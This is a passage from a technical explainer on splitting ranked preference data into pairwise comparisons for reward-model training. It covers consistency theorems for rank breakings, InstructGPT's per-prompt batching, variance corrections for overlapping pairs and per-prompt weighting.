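Multiplying the probabilities of two such orders gives the probability that both occur, not the probability of the full ranking. If we add a fourth response, D, with a worth of 1, the probabilities of A over B and C over D multiply to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. This is the total probability of the six rankings that satisfy both orders. One of the six, ABCD, has probability 1/8.

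The pairs must also be chosen without regard to the ranking. Suppose someone always pairs the first-ranked response with the second and the third with the fourth. Among the rankings in which this pairs A with B and C with D, A is above B with probability 23/38 (0.605), not 2/3. The main reason is that A and B usually take the top two places in these rankings. When they do, the odds that A is above B are only 3 to 2, because A is likely to come second when B comes first.

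### Riffled independence

The probability of a whole ranking can be calculated from the orders of two separate groups and one more factor. *Uncovering the Riffled Independence Structure of Rankings* (Huang and Guestrin, 2010) first shows why ordinary independence is unsuitable for positions in a ranking. Suppose the positions of some vegetables are independent of the positions of some fruits. If a vegetable and a fruit could each come third, independence would give a positive probability to both coming third at once, which is impossible. Each group would therefore have to occupy the same set of positions in every ranking.

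Riffled independence makes a weaker assumption. The judge ranks each group separately and then interleaves the two rankings, much as a riffle shuffle combines two halves of a deck without changing the order within either half. For groups G and H and a full ranking σ,

$$P(\sigma) = m\big(\tau_{GH}(\sigma)\big) \times f_G\big(\phi_G(\sigma)\big) \times g_H\big(\phi_H(\sigma)\big)$$

Here φ_G(σ) is the order of G's members among themselves, φ_H(σ) is the same for H, and the interleaving τ_GH(σ) records which group holds each place. m, f_G and g_H are probability distributions over the interleaving, G's order and H's order, and these three parts must be independent of one another. *Riffled Independence for Efficient Inference with Partial Rankings* (Huang, Kapoor and Guestrin, 2014) gives the example of the ranking corn, oranges, peas, apples. Its parts are corn over peas, oranges over apples,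 and the interleaving vegetable, fruit, vegetable, fruit.

Huang and Guestrin test the idea on 5,738 ballots from the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election. Voters ranked five candidates, and each of the 120 possible rankings received votes. The closest distribution with ordinary independence always puts the winner, Charles Kiesler, first. This gives most rankings a probability of zero, so the distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the votes, a measure that is zero for a perfect match, is infinite. A riffle-independent model with Ira Iscoe in one group and the other four candidates in the other fits far better, with a divergence of 0.0398. The fit depends on the grouping, since separating Kiesler instead gives 0.0841.

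One can divide the groups again to form a hierarchy. Huang and colleagues report that an algorithm, given 5,000 of these ballots and no information about the candidates, found a hierarchy whose smallest groups matched the research, clinical and community psychologists. Their model has 11 free parameters, compared with 119 for an arbitrary distribution over rankings of five candidates.

Plackett–Luce makes the orders within separate groups independent of each other, but it generally lacks riffled independence. Suppose A and B form one group, C and D form the other, and the four have worths 4, 2, 1 and 1. The first group fills the top two places with probability 5/12. Multiplying by 2/3 for A over B and 1/2 for C over D gives 5/36 (0.139), but the true probability of ABCD is 1/8 (0.125). The two differ because the way the groups interleave is not independent of the order of A and B.

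If G and H are riffle independent, the position of any item in G is independent of which of two items in H ranks higher. Huang and colleagues look for this pattern to find suitable groups. Checking for it requires many rankings of the same items, so it can't be done for a prompt whose sampled responses have only one ranking.

### Independence between rankings

Training on a dataset also multiplies the probabilities of different rankings, which assumes that the rankings are independent of one another given the scores. This assumption neither implies nor follows from the one that lets a single ranking's probability factor into its parts. The pairs within a ranking can overlap even if a different person ranks the responses to each prompt. If one person ranks everything, splitting each ranking into disjoint pairs does not make that person's judgments on different prompts independent.

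Rastogi and colleagues test whether two populations have the same preferences by repeatedly reassigning the data between them at random. They keep the pairs from each ranking together because they assume that the rankings are independent but can't assume this for the pairs.

Differences in taste between annotators can make their rankings dependent. Suppose half of a pool of annotators pick the longer of two responses with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Across the pool, the longer response wins half the time. If two randomly chosen annotators each judge one prompt, the probability that both pick the longer response is 0.25. If one annotator judges both prompts, the probability of picking the longer response each time is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. The same dependence arises within a single ranking that includes two disjoint pairs, each with a long and a short response.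 An annotator's taste for length raises the utilities of both long responses together, so across the pool neither the utilities nor the outcomes of the two pairs are independent.

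## Which splits recover the right scores

InstructGPT's reward model was fitted to overlapping pairs, and the product of their probabilities is not the probability of a ranking. The fitted scores can still be right because they depend only on where the loss has its minimum, which can be at the right scores even when the loss gets the joint probability wrong.

A product of this kind is a composite likelihood. Each factor is correct for its own part of the data, but the product leaves out the dependence between the parts. It can still recover the true scores, as the all-pairs loss shows. Averaged over many rankings, this loss is the sum of the average losses for each pair, whether or not the pairs are independent. The average loss for A against B depends only on how often A ranks above B, and it is lowest when the scores predict that frequency. The true scores predict the right frequency for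 every pair, so they minimise the total. The estimate is therefore consistent, meaning that it converges to the true scores as the number of rankings grows. Dependence between the pairs affects how fast it converges, and ignoring it makes the scores look more certain than they are.

The same argument covers any split chosen without looking at the ranking, such as random disjoint pairs or all triples. It doesn't cover pairs chosen by their position in the ranking, because that choice affects which results enter the data.

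### The condition on the odds

Let n_ij be the number of times that a split produces "i over j", summed over all rankings and multiplied by any weights. Zhao and Xia fit the scores by maximising

$$\sum_{i \neq j} n_{ij} \log \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

where w_i is the worth of response i. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so for every response i

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \left[ n_{ij} - (n_{ij} + n_{ji}) \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j} \right] = 0$$

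The first term in the bracket is the number of times i beat j, and the second is the number that the scores predict. Each response must therefore win as many comparisons in total as the scores predict.

If the expected counts satisfy n_ij / n_ji = w_i / w_j for the true worths, every bracket is zero and the true scores solve all the equations. They are the only solution, apart from adding a constant to every score, as long as the comparisons link all the responses. So a split recovers the true scores if each pair enters the data with the right expected odds, regardless of how often it enters.

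Splitting a ranking into all its pairs gives each response one win for every response ranked below it. Han and Xu use this to show that fitting scores to these pairs makes the predicted average ranks match the observed ones. In the running example, where A, B and C have worths 4, 2 and 1, their average ranks are 1.53, 2 and 2.47.

### Five splits of the running example

This example uses 105 rankings in exactly the proportions that Plackett–Luce predicts: 40 ABC, 20 ACB, 24 BAC, 6 BCA, 10 CAB and 5 CBA. The next table groups their pairwise comparisons by the two responses' positions. For example, A came first and B second in 40 rankings, and B came first and A second in 24.

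| Comparison | Positions 1 and 2 | Positions 1 and 3 | Positions 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B : B over A | 40 : 24 | 20 : 6 | 10 : 5 |
| A over C : C over A | 20 : 10 | 40 : 5 | 24 : 6 |
| B over C : C over B | 6 : 5 | 24 : 10 | 40 : 20 |

Every pairwise split adds up some of these columns. The all-pairs split uses all three, the split that pairs the first response with each of the others uses the first two, the adjacent split uses the first and third, and the best-versus-worst split uses only the second. The last row below is for a judge who names only the worst response, which then loses to each of the others.

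| Split | A : B | A : C | B : C | Fitted worths of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70 : 35 = 2 | 84 : 21 = 4 | 70 : 35 = 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
| First against each other | 60 : 30 = 2 | 60 : 15 = 4 | 30 : 15 = 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Adjacent | 50 : 29 = 1.72 | 44 : 16 = 2.75 | 46 : 25 = 1.84 | 2.92, 1.76, 1 |
| Best versus worst | 20 : 6 = 3.33 | 40 : 5 = 8 | 24 : 10 = 2.4 | 8, 2.4, 1 |
| Each other against last | 30 : 11 = 2.73 | 64 : 11 = 5.82 | 64 : 30 = 2.13 | 5.82, 2.13, 1 |

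The adjacent split shrinks the gaps between scores. No set of worths fits all three of its odds, because the odds of A over C would have to be 1.72 × 1.84, or 3.17, and they are 2.75. Maximum likelihood therefore gives a compromise. The best-versus-worst split stretches the gaps, making the score difference between A and C 2.08 instead of 1.39, which is 50% larger. More data would not correct either split, since these counts already match the true probabilities exactly.

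The first column shows the cause of the shrinking. A is twice as likely as B to come first, but A is more likely to come second after B (4/5) than B is after A (2/3). This lowers the odds from 2:1 to 5:3, since 2 × (2/3)/(4/5) = 5/3. In the middle column, the same effect raises A's odds because B is more likely than A to drop to last place. The two errors cancel when a split includes both columns.

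All five splits keep the order A, B, C. Under Plackett–Luce, whichever two positions a pair of responses occupies, the one with the higher worth is more likely to be ranked higher. A distorted split may therefore do little harm when the only question is which of two responses is better, at least if every pair has plenty of data. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the distortion because it uses the sizes of the gaps between scores.

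### Longer rankings distort more

The distortion depends on K. For responses of nearly equal worth, one can work out what fraction of a true score gap each pair of positions returns. Comparing positions i and j, with i above j, multiplies the gap by

$$\frac{1}{K-i} + \frac{1}{K-i-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{K-j+1}$$

For K = 3, the factor is 1/2 for positions 1 and 2, 3/2 for positions 1 and 3, and 1 for positions 2 and 3. A split's overall factor is the average over the pairs of positions it uses.

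| Split | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First against each other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjacent | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Best versus worst | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.72 |

With nine responses, the adjacent split returns about a third of each small gap, while best versus worst, which is still used to train language models directly, returns almost three times the gap. If every prompt has the same number of responses, a common factor is fairly harmless because rescaling the scores can undo it. If the number of responses varies from 4 to 9, as in InstructGPT's data, the factor varies too, and the same difference in quality produces different score gaps on different prompts.

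### Which breakings are consistent

Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved the first general results in 2013. They don't maximise a likelihood. Their method looks for worths that satisfy a balance equation for each response:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\, w_j = w_i \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ji}$$

This is faster to solve and leads to the same condition on the odds. With all pairs in the running example, A's 70 wins over B times B's worth of 2 is 140, and B's 35 wins over A times A's worth of 4 is also 140. The paper shows that a breaking, its term for a pairwise split defined by positions, is consistent under Plackett–Luce exactly when it returns the true odds for every pair.

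Position-k breakings meet this condition. They compare A and B only if both are still available at stage k and one of them wins that stage. By Luce's choice axiom, the odds that the winner is A rather than B are w_A to w_B, whatever else is available. Summing the counts over all the sets that could remain, or over several values of k, doesn't change these odds. All pairs is the union of every position-k breaking, so it is consistent, and so are the comparisons from a judge who ranks only the top few. The adjacent breaking shrinks any gaps between worths, so it is consistent only if all the worths are equal.

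A second paper by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, from 2014, proves the converse: under Plackett–Luce, no other breaking is consistent. Zhao and Xia extend this to weighted breakings. The weights may differ from one position-k breaking to another, but all the edges within one must have the same weight. The running example shows why. Give the three columns of the count table weights g₁₂, g₁₃ and g₂₃. The odds of A over B are right if

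$$\frac{40 g_{12} + 20 g_{13} + 10 g_{23}}{24 g_{12} + 6 g_{13} + 5 g_{23}} = 2$$

which simplifies to g₁₂ = g₁₃. The other two pairs give the same equation, and g₂₃ can take any value.

The proofs for longer rankings use induction. Any run of neighbouring positions within a consistent breaking must satisfy the same rule, which fixes every weight except the one on the edge from first place to last. If that weight differed from the others in the position-1 breaking, subtracting the consistent parts would leave only best versus worst. The 2014 paper proves that best versus worst alone is inconsistent for every noise distribution it considers, so the weight can't differ.

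The same paper shows that at most one single pair of positions can be consistent, either the top two or the bottom two. For Plackett–Luce it is the bottom two, which form the last position-k breaking. (An example in the paper names the top two, but this contradicts its own theorem and the 40 to 24 count above.)

Zhao and Xia also allow weights that depend on which responses are compared instead of where they ranked. Some pairs may get more weight than others, but a pair's weight must be the same whichever response wins. Counting A's wins over B twice and B's wins once would double the learned odds that A beats B. The weighted pairs must also link all the responses.

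### When the noise is not Gumbel

These results depend on how the judge produces rankings. For the earlier judge, who eliminates the worst response first and obeys Luce's axiom in doing so, the 2014 paper shows that the consistent breakings are the mirror images of the position-k breakings, comparing a position with every position above it. With worths 4, 2 and 1, this judge puts A first in 64 of 105 rankings, B in 30 and C in 11. Comparing the first response with each of the others therefore gives A-to-C odds of 5.82 instead of 4, while comparing the last response with each of the others gives exactly 4.

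Splitting a ranking into all its pairs recovers the right scores for both judges. It counts how often A ranks above B in complete rankings, and this frequency doesn't depend on how the judge placed the other responses. If the noise in the judge's utilities is symmetric, as normal noise is, using all pairs with equal weights is the only consistent split. The 2014 paper proves this for unweighted splits, and Zhao and Xia prove it for weighted ones under further conditions that normal noise satisfies.

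The loss must also use the correct formula for the probability that one response beats another. If each score has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, A beats B with probability Φ((r_A − r_B)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal weights give the right win frequencies, but a logistic loss would still convert them into slightly wrong scores.

Splits that give the same scores under Plackett–Luce can give different ones when the rankings don't follow that model. In the earlier example, half of the judges rank response C first and the rest rank it last. All three responses have an average rank of 2, so training on all pairs gives them equal worths. Pairing only the first-ranked response with each of the others gives C twice the worth of either other response. A large difference between the two fits is therefore a sign that Plackett–Luce does not describe how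 the judges rank responses.

### Weights and partial rankings

Ashish Khetan and Sewoong Oh, in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, study judges who leave some responses unordered. Their method looks for separators, which are responses that the judge has ordered relative to every other response and that have at least one response below them. It keeps only the comparisons between each separator and the responses below it. In one of their examples, a judge's partial order of six items contains 13 pairwise preferences but only two separators, and the method keeps six comparisons. Using all 13 would generally give an inconsistent estimate of the scores. A judge who names only the worst response provides no separators, and the last row of the earlier table shows what happens if the pairs are used anyway.

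Their results assume that the form of the partial order is fixed before the judge sees the items. A judge who leaves responses unordered because they are hard to tell apart breaks this assumption.

The estimated scores are consistent whatever weight each separator gets, so Khetan and Oh choose the weights for precision. A separator in position p of a list of K has K − p responses after it, and each of its comparisons with them gets a weight of 1/(K − p). For a full ranking of four, this gives 1/3 to each pair that includes the first response, 1/2 to each remaining pair that includes the second, and 1 to the last pair. Each separator's comparisons then have a total weight of 1, however many there are.

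With these weights, they prove a bound on the typical error of a score:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \lVert \hat r - r \rVert_2 \le \frac{C_b}{\alpha \gamma} \sqrt{\frac{d \log d}{\sum_j \ell_j}}, \qquad C_b = 4\sqrt{2}\, e^{4b} (1 + e^{2b})^2$$

Here d is the number of items, ℓ_j is the number of separators in ranking j, and the true scores lie between −b and b. The number α is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the sets of ranked items are better connected. The number γ is also at most 1 and falls when separators lie near the bottom of the list. The bound holds with high probability once there are enough rankings.

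The bound is useful mainly for its rate, since quadrupling the number of separators halves it and the number of separators needed grows only slightly faster than the number of items. It is far too loose to serve as a guarantee for a particular dataset, because C_b is about 52 million for b = 2, the value that Khetan and Oh use in their simulations.

For full rankings, the weights make little difference. In a large-sample calculation with three equally good responses, equally weighted pairs need about 4% more rankings than the exact stagewise likelihood to reach the same precision. Weighting the pairs by 1/(K − p) reduces this to 2%. Comparing only the first response with each of the others needs 75% more, because it ignores the order of the other two. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that the exact likelihood is asymptotically at least as precise as using all pairs.

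### What the simulations found

Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013) generated up to 1,000 Plackett–Luce rankings of 10 items and repeated the experiment 1,840 times. Splitting each ranking into all its pairs gave the same mean squared error as an iterative maximum-likelihood algorithm, while using only adjacent pairs did worse than both. In a test with 100 rankings of 10 items, including more of the top positions in the split reduced the error but took longer.

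They then used 5,000 people's rankings of 10 kinds of sushi, treating the maximum-likelihood scores from the full dataset as the true scores. Using all pairs from each ranking again beat using only adjacent pairs, but it no longer matched maximum likelihood. They attribute this to the Plackett–Luce model fitting the sushi data poorly.

An inconsistent split may recover the order almost as well as a consistent one. The 2014 paper simulated up to 200 rankings of five items with normal noise, where only the split into all pairs is consistent. Dropping the comparison between fourth and fifth place lowered the Kendall correlation with the true order by only 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1.

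Khetan and Oh ran larger simulations, with 1,024 items whose scores were spread between −2 and 2. In one, each judge saw 128 items and provided separators at eight random positions. The squared error of the consistent method fell in inverse proportion to the number of rankings. A method that used the same number of pairs, chosen at random from each partial order, stopped improving. However, they note that an inconsistent method can have the smaller error when data is scarce.

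The adjacent split shrinks the gaps between scores, which also shrinks the random errors. With three equally good responses, its scores have a variance about 42% below that of the exact likelihood. A team with few rankings might accept the smaller gaps to get the lower variance.

Weights mattered most when the sets differed in size. In another simulation by Khetan and Oh, 1,024 judges each ranked their top 8 out of 128 items, and 81,920 judges each compared two items. The rankings produced about a million pairs, so the two-item comparisons made up 7% of the terms in an equally weighted loss, though they accounted for 10/11 of the judges' choices. The mean squared error was roughly 10 times as large with equal weights as with weights of 1/(K − p). The imbalance is much smaller for lists of 4 to 9 responses.

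Zhao and Xia compared three methods on rankings of 10 items with true scores drawn between 0 and 5, averaging over 50,000 trials. With many rankings, two rounds of an algorithm that approximates the exact likelihood gave the smallest error and took the longest. Khetan and Oh's method was the fastest and had the largest error. Zhao and Xia's version, which gives more weight to pairs with similar estimated scores, was between the two in both speed and error.

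### One ranking per prompt

Most of these theorems and simulations assume that many judges rank the same items or overlapping sets of them. Han and Xu prove that splitting into all pairs is consistent even as the number of items grows without limit, but each item must appear in enough sets to connect it to the rest. In language-model training, a response usually appears in one set, for one prompt, and is ranked once.

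A single ranking cannot determine separate scores for its responses. Zhao and Xia prove that the fitted scores stay finite only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. If the only ranking puts A first, B second and C third, no chain leads from C to A, and raising A's score always improves the fit. The missing information has to come from other prompts, through a network that uses the same parameters to score the responses to all of them.

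Zhu and colleagues analyse a simple version of this, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, and that each prompt has one Plackett–Luce ranking. Both the exact likelihood and the all-pairs loss recover the weights, in the directions that the comparisons cover, as the number of prompts n grows. The error falls roughly as √(d/n), where d is now the number of features. Their bound for all pairs grows more slowly with K than their bound for the exact likelihood, but they suspect that the difference is only due to a loose proof.

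The condition on the odds explains why repeated rankings are unnecessary here. Under a consistent split, the expected gradient at the true scores is zero for each prompt, so it is also zero for the whole dataset. This holds for any network that can represent the true scores. But a neural network's loss can have other minima, and training may stop before reaching any minimum. If the network can't represent the true scores, its scores will be a compromise between prompts, and two consistent splits may lead to different compromises because they weight the comparisons differently.

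### Rankings with no randomness

The theorems also need the judge to be random in the way the model describes, because the gaps between scores come from how often judgments conflict. Ranking responses by sorting a reward model's scores produces no conflicts. Source scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 always give ABC, and so do any other scores in the same order. A beats C every time under both all pairs and best versus worst, so the estimated odds are infinite. The same is true of a scoring program or an AI judge that always returns the same order.

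In this situation no split recovers the gaps, so the distinction between consistent and inconsistent splits no longer applies. The split still affects the result because training stops after a finite number of steps. Starting from equal scores, the first step on ABC changes the scores of A, B and C by +1, 0 and −1 under all pairs, in units of the step size, and by +0.67, +0.17 and −0.83 under the stagewise split. The gap between B and C is therefore equal to the gap between A and B under all pairs and twice as large under the stagewise split, and neither pattern reflects the source scores.

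A shared network doesn't restore the missing information. If it can reproduce every order in the dataset, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores. Otherwise, its mistakes keep the scores finite, but the gaps between them depend on which responses the network can't reliably distinguish.

Someone who has the source scores can restore the randomness by adding independent Gumbel noise to each score before sorting. The rankings then follow Plackett–Luce with those scores, and the theorems apply again. However, this deliberately makes some rankings wrong, and it takes many rankings to estimate score gaps that could be computed directly from the source scores.

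## Training a reward model on comparisons that share responses

The all-pairs split recovers the right scores given enough rankings, but a reward model trained on those pairs can still do badly on new prompts. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons. Both the training procedure and any estimate of the model's accuracy have to account for this overlap.

### Scoring each response once

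For a prompt with K ranked responses, numbered from best to worst, the all-pairs loss is

$$L(x) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)$$

A training step with this loss goes as follows:

1. Run the reward model once on each response, together with the prompt, to get K scores.
2. For every pair, subtract the score of the lower-ranked response from that of the higher-ranked one, and take −log σ of the difference.
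3. Add up the results and divide by the number of pairs, K(K−1)/2.
4. Average over the prompts in the batch and update the model. All the pairs from one prompt go in the same batch.

Suppose the current scores of A, B and C correspond to worths of 4, 2 and 1, and the judge ranks them in that order. The loss is −(ln 2/3 + ln 4/5 + ln 2/3)/3, or 0.345. A gradient step raises A's score by 0.178 times the step size and lowers C's by the same amount. B's score does not change, because its win over C and its loss to A cancel. Only K score gradients, one per response, pass back through the network, however many pairs there are.

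Scoring each response once saves a lot of computation, because handling the pairs separately would mean processing every response K−1 times. Dividing the total loss by the number of pairs also makes it easy to check, since a model that gives every response the same score has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, for any K.

### What OpenAI found with InstructGPT

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described this procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They trained the reward model on rankings of 4 to 9 responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made the model overfit, meaning that it got better at judging the training comparisons but worse at judging new ones.

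Ouyang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to repeated updates on the same responses. If each comparison is a separate data point, each of a prompt's K responses can contribute to K−1 gradient updates in one epoch (a full pass over the data). Their reward model already tended to overfit after one epoch, so repetition within an epoch did the same harm as extra epochs. Treating all of a prompt's comparisons as a single batch element stopped the overfitting. They report much better validation accuracy and log loss, but give no figures.

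The final model had 6 billion parameters and trained for one epoch in batches of 64 prompts. Each batch held up to 576 responses and 2,304 comparisons. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but additional epochs quickly raised the validation loss.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports a test on new labelers. The researchers divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers whose data they were trained on. This shows that the models had learned more than the habits of particular labelers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of batching each prompt's comparisons together.

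### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The pairwise loss is still standard. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book presents it as the canonical way to train a reward model, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for pairwise preference data. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses it to train models of roughly 0.5 to 2 billion parameters.

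Lambert reports that people with several comparisons per prompt typically put them in one batch and average their losses, and that most train for a single epoch. He says many projects have modified the loss without settling on a best practice. For example, Meta added a margin for Llama 2 that required a larger score gap when annotators had a stronger preference, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. Lambert also warns that much leading research stays inside large companies, so published recipes may not represent what their developers do.

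Some recipes count batches in pairs. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which describes a dataset of AI ratings, reports training a 13-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch on batches of 512 pairs, or 1,024 responses. Counting pairs is the same as counting prompts when each prompt has only one pair. If the pairs come from longer rankings, later users of the data can group them only if someone has recorded which prompt each pair belongs to.

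### Why a model can memorise shuffled pairs

A ranking of nine responses has 362,880 possible orders, so it carries at most log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5 bits of information. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives 36 comparisons, which could carry 36 bits if they were independent. Much of the information in the pairs is therefore repeated.

If the pairs are shuffled, the model may train on "A over B" and "B over C" thousands of steps before it reaches "A over C". If it has memorized that A ranked high and C ranked low, it can predict the third comparison without having learned what makes an answer good. At K = 9, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs amounts to eight passes over the responses.

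Grouping leaves the total loss unchanged if every pair keeps the same weight, but it changes when the gradients are computed. In a grouped batch, the gradients for all 36 pairs come from a model that has not yet trained on that prompt, so none of them reinforces what the model memorized from the other 35 pairs. Dividing by K(K−1)/2 is a separate choice that affects how much each prompt counts.

### How much the overlap matters for the variance

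If responses A, B and C are equally good, A beats each of the other two with probability 1/2. A ranks first among the three with probability 1/3, so the covariance of its two wins is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Each win has variance 1/4, so their correlation is 1/3. "A over B" and "B over C" have a correlation of −1/3, because a higher rank for B makes the first less likely and the second more likely.

To see what these correlations do to the scores, let W_A be the number of comparisons that A wins over n rankings of the same K responses. When the scores are nearly equal, a score gap of one unit changes a win probability by about 1/4. The condition that each response wins as often as the scores predict then gives

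$$\hat r_A - \hat r_B \approx \frac{4\,(W_A - W_B)}{nK}$$

In a single ranking, W_A − W_B is the number of places between A and B, positive if A is higher and negative if B is. For two random places out of K, the average square of this difference is K(K+1)/6, which is the true variance.

Now treat the pairs as independent. The direct comparison between A and B changes W_A − W_B by +1 or −1 and so has variance 1. Each of the other K−2 responses adds one comparison with A and one with B, with a combined variance of 1/2. The total is K/2, and the ratio of the two variances is

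$$\frac{K(K+1)/6}{K/2} = \frac{K+1}{3}$$

The true variance of a score difference is therefore 1.67 times the apparent variance at K = 4 and 3.33 times at K = 9. A 95% interval based on the apparent variance would contain the true difference about 87% of the time with four responses and 72% with nine. In the running example, where the worths are 4, 2 and 1, unequal worths change the ratio only a little. It is 1.30 for the difference between A and C, compared with 1.33 for three responses of equal worth.

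Dividing the number of pairs by this factor gives the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative. The six pairs from four responses are equivalent to 3.6 independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs from nine are equivalent to 10.8.

### Computing the variance by whole prompt

The remedy is to treat the prompt, with all its pairs, as the unit of data. Zhu and colleagues give the large-sample variance of the all-pairs estimate in this form. Let G be the gradient of the summed loss for one whole ranking, and let Σ be the average curvature of that loss, both at the true parameters. With n prompts, the variance is V/n, where

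$$V = \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[GG^{\top}\big]\, \Sigma^{-1}$$

If the pairs were independent, the middle term would equal Σ and V would reduce to Σ⁻¹, which is what standard software reports given a list of pairs. When the worths are equal, the middle term is exactly (K+1)/3 times Σ, whatever features the reward model uses. The correction therefore also applies when each prompt has only one ranking and the model is trained on many prompts.

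Resampling avoids the algebra. The analyst draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each one, recomputes the quantity of interest, and repeats. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. Retraining a large reward model on each resample usually takes too much compute, but resampling the test prompts to estimate the uncertainty in its accuracy takes only seconds. If each labeler ranked responses to many prompts, resampling labelers is safer, because one person's taste can affect all of their rankings.

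The correction also applies to test accuracy. If a model ranks K responses no better than chance, treating the pairs as independent understates the variance of its accuracy by a factor of (2K+5)/9, which is 1.44 for four responses and 2.56 for nine. A small gain over chance or another model can therefore look more certain than it is.

### Compared with the stagewise likelihood

If the judge follows the Plackett–Luce model, the stagewise likelihood uses all the information in a ranking. Fisher information measures how precisely the data determine an estimate. Summed over the scores, it is 1 − 1/m for a stage where the judge chooses from m equally good responses, and 1/2 for a single pair. One such choice therefore gives as much information as 2 − 2/m independent comparisons.

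With four responses, the stages add up to 3/2 + 4/3 + 1 = 3.83 comparisons. The all-pairs estimate is equivalent to 3.6, so it is 94% as efficient and needs about 6.5% more rankings for the same precision.

| K | Pairs | All pairs, in independent comparisons | Stagewise, in independent comparisons | Efficiency of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.83 | 94% |
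| 6 | 15 | 6.43 | 7.10 | 91% |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.34 | 88% |

The efficiency falls towards 75% for very long lists, but people seldom rank lists that long. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask for preferences over no more than seven options.

These figures agree with their theorem that the exact likelihood has the smaller large-sample variance. (The information matrix that they print for the exact likelihood counts each pair twice. At K = 2 the two methods are identical, yet the printed formulas give variances that differ by a factor of two. Without the correction, the efficiency of all pairs at K = 4 would seem to be 47%.)

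Their bounds for finite samples favour all pairs, though they suspect that a loose proof is the reason. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the all-pairs estimate is at most

$$C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}$$

where d is the number of features, B limits the size of the true parameters, λ is a small constant that the analyst chooses, and γ is smaller when the scores can be further apart. The bound for the exact likelihood has an additional factor of K⁴ next to d + log(1/δ), which multiplies that part of the error by up to 81 at K = 9, and a smaller γ. In both bounds, n is the number of prompts, so turning one ranking into 36 pairs doesn't increase the sample size.

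Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation with three unknown parameters, 10 to 500 rankings, and lists of four and nine responses. The errors from the exact likelihood and from all pairs both shrank as the number of rankings grew. The exact likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was wider for nine responses than for four. This agrees with the calculation, in which the typical error of all pairs is about 3% larger at K = 4 and 7% larger at K = 9. But a model with three parameters can't overfit the way a 6-billion-parameter network can.

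*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* reports that Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting rankings into pairs ran faster and performed better in experiments than fitting Plackett–Luce to the same rankings. Their theory, however, shows that longer rankings can make the Plackett–Luce fit more sample-efficient. According to the same paper, Xu and Kankanhalli found that when preferences are almost certain, a slight change in one probability can cause large changes in others, and that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to this than Bradley–Terry.

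Neither loss has a clear computational advantage in reward-model training, since both need each response scored once and the arithmetic on the K scores is trivial. The main tradeoff is that the Plackett–Luce loss gains 6 to 14% in effective data, while the all-pairs loss can still give the right scores for some judges who don't follow the Plackett–Luce model. All pairs is probably the better choice for a team that doubts whether its labelers pick from the top down.

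More precise scores don't guarantee a better language model. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however much data there is. The loss comes from responses that rarely appear in the comparisons and get a high score by chance. To avoid it, they subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each score before choosing. Treating overlapping pairs as independent makes that allowance too small.

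### How much weight each prompt should get

If every prompt has the same number of responses, K, dividing the loss by K(K−1)/2 only rescales it. If the number varies, the division also changes what the model learns. Suppose half the prompts have four responses and half have nine. With equal weight on every pair, the nine-response prompts supply 36 of every 42 terms in the loss, or 86%. Lambert gives this imbalance as the reason for averaging within each prompt.

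Weighting every prompt equally makes the estimate less precise, because a ranking of nine responses contains more information than a shorter one. When all responses have equal worth, the most precise estimate comes from weighting each pair in proportion to 1/(K+1), which offsets the growing overlap between pairs as K increases. The next table shows the effect on the half-and-half dataset and includes the weight of 1/(K−1) that Hajek and colleagues use.

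| Weight on each pair | Total weight of a nine-response prompt relative to a four-response one | Efficiency relative to the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 94% |
| 1/(K−1) | 2.25 | 98% |
| 1/(K+1) | 3 | 100% |
| 2/(K(K−1)) | 1 | 75% |

On these figures, InstructGPT's weighting wastes a quarter of the data, while equal weight per pair wastes only 6%. But the calculation assumes that randomness within each ranking is the only source of error. If a labeler misreads the prompt, all 36 comparisons may be wrong together. When such errors dominate, the variance grows with the square of the number of pairs, and equal weight per prompt is most precise.

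The number of responses, K, may also depend on the type of prompt. Labelers can rank nine short answers in the time it takes to read four long ones, so weighting every pair equally could produce a reward model that is good mainly at judging short answers. Weighting each pair by 1/(K−1) is a reasonable compromise when K varies and nobody knows which kind of error dominates.

### How each fault shows up

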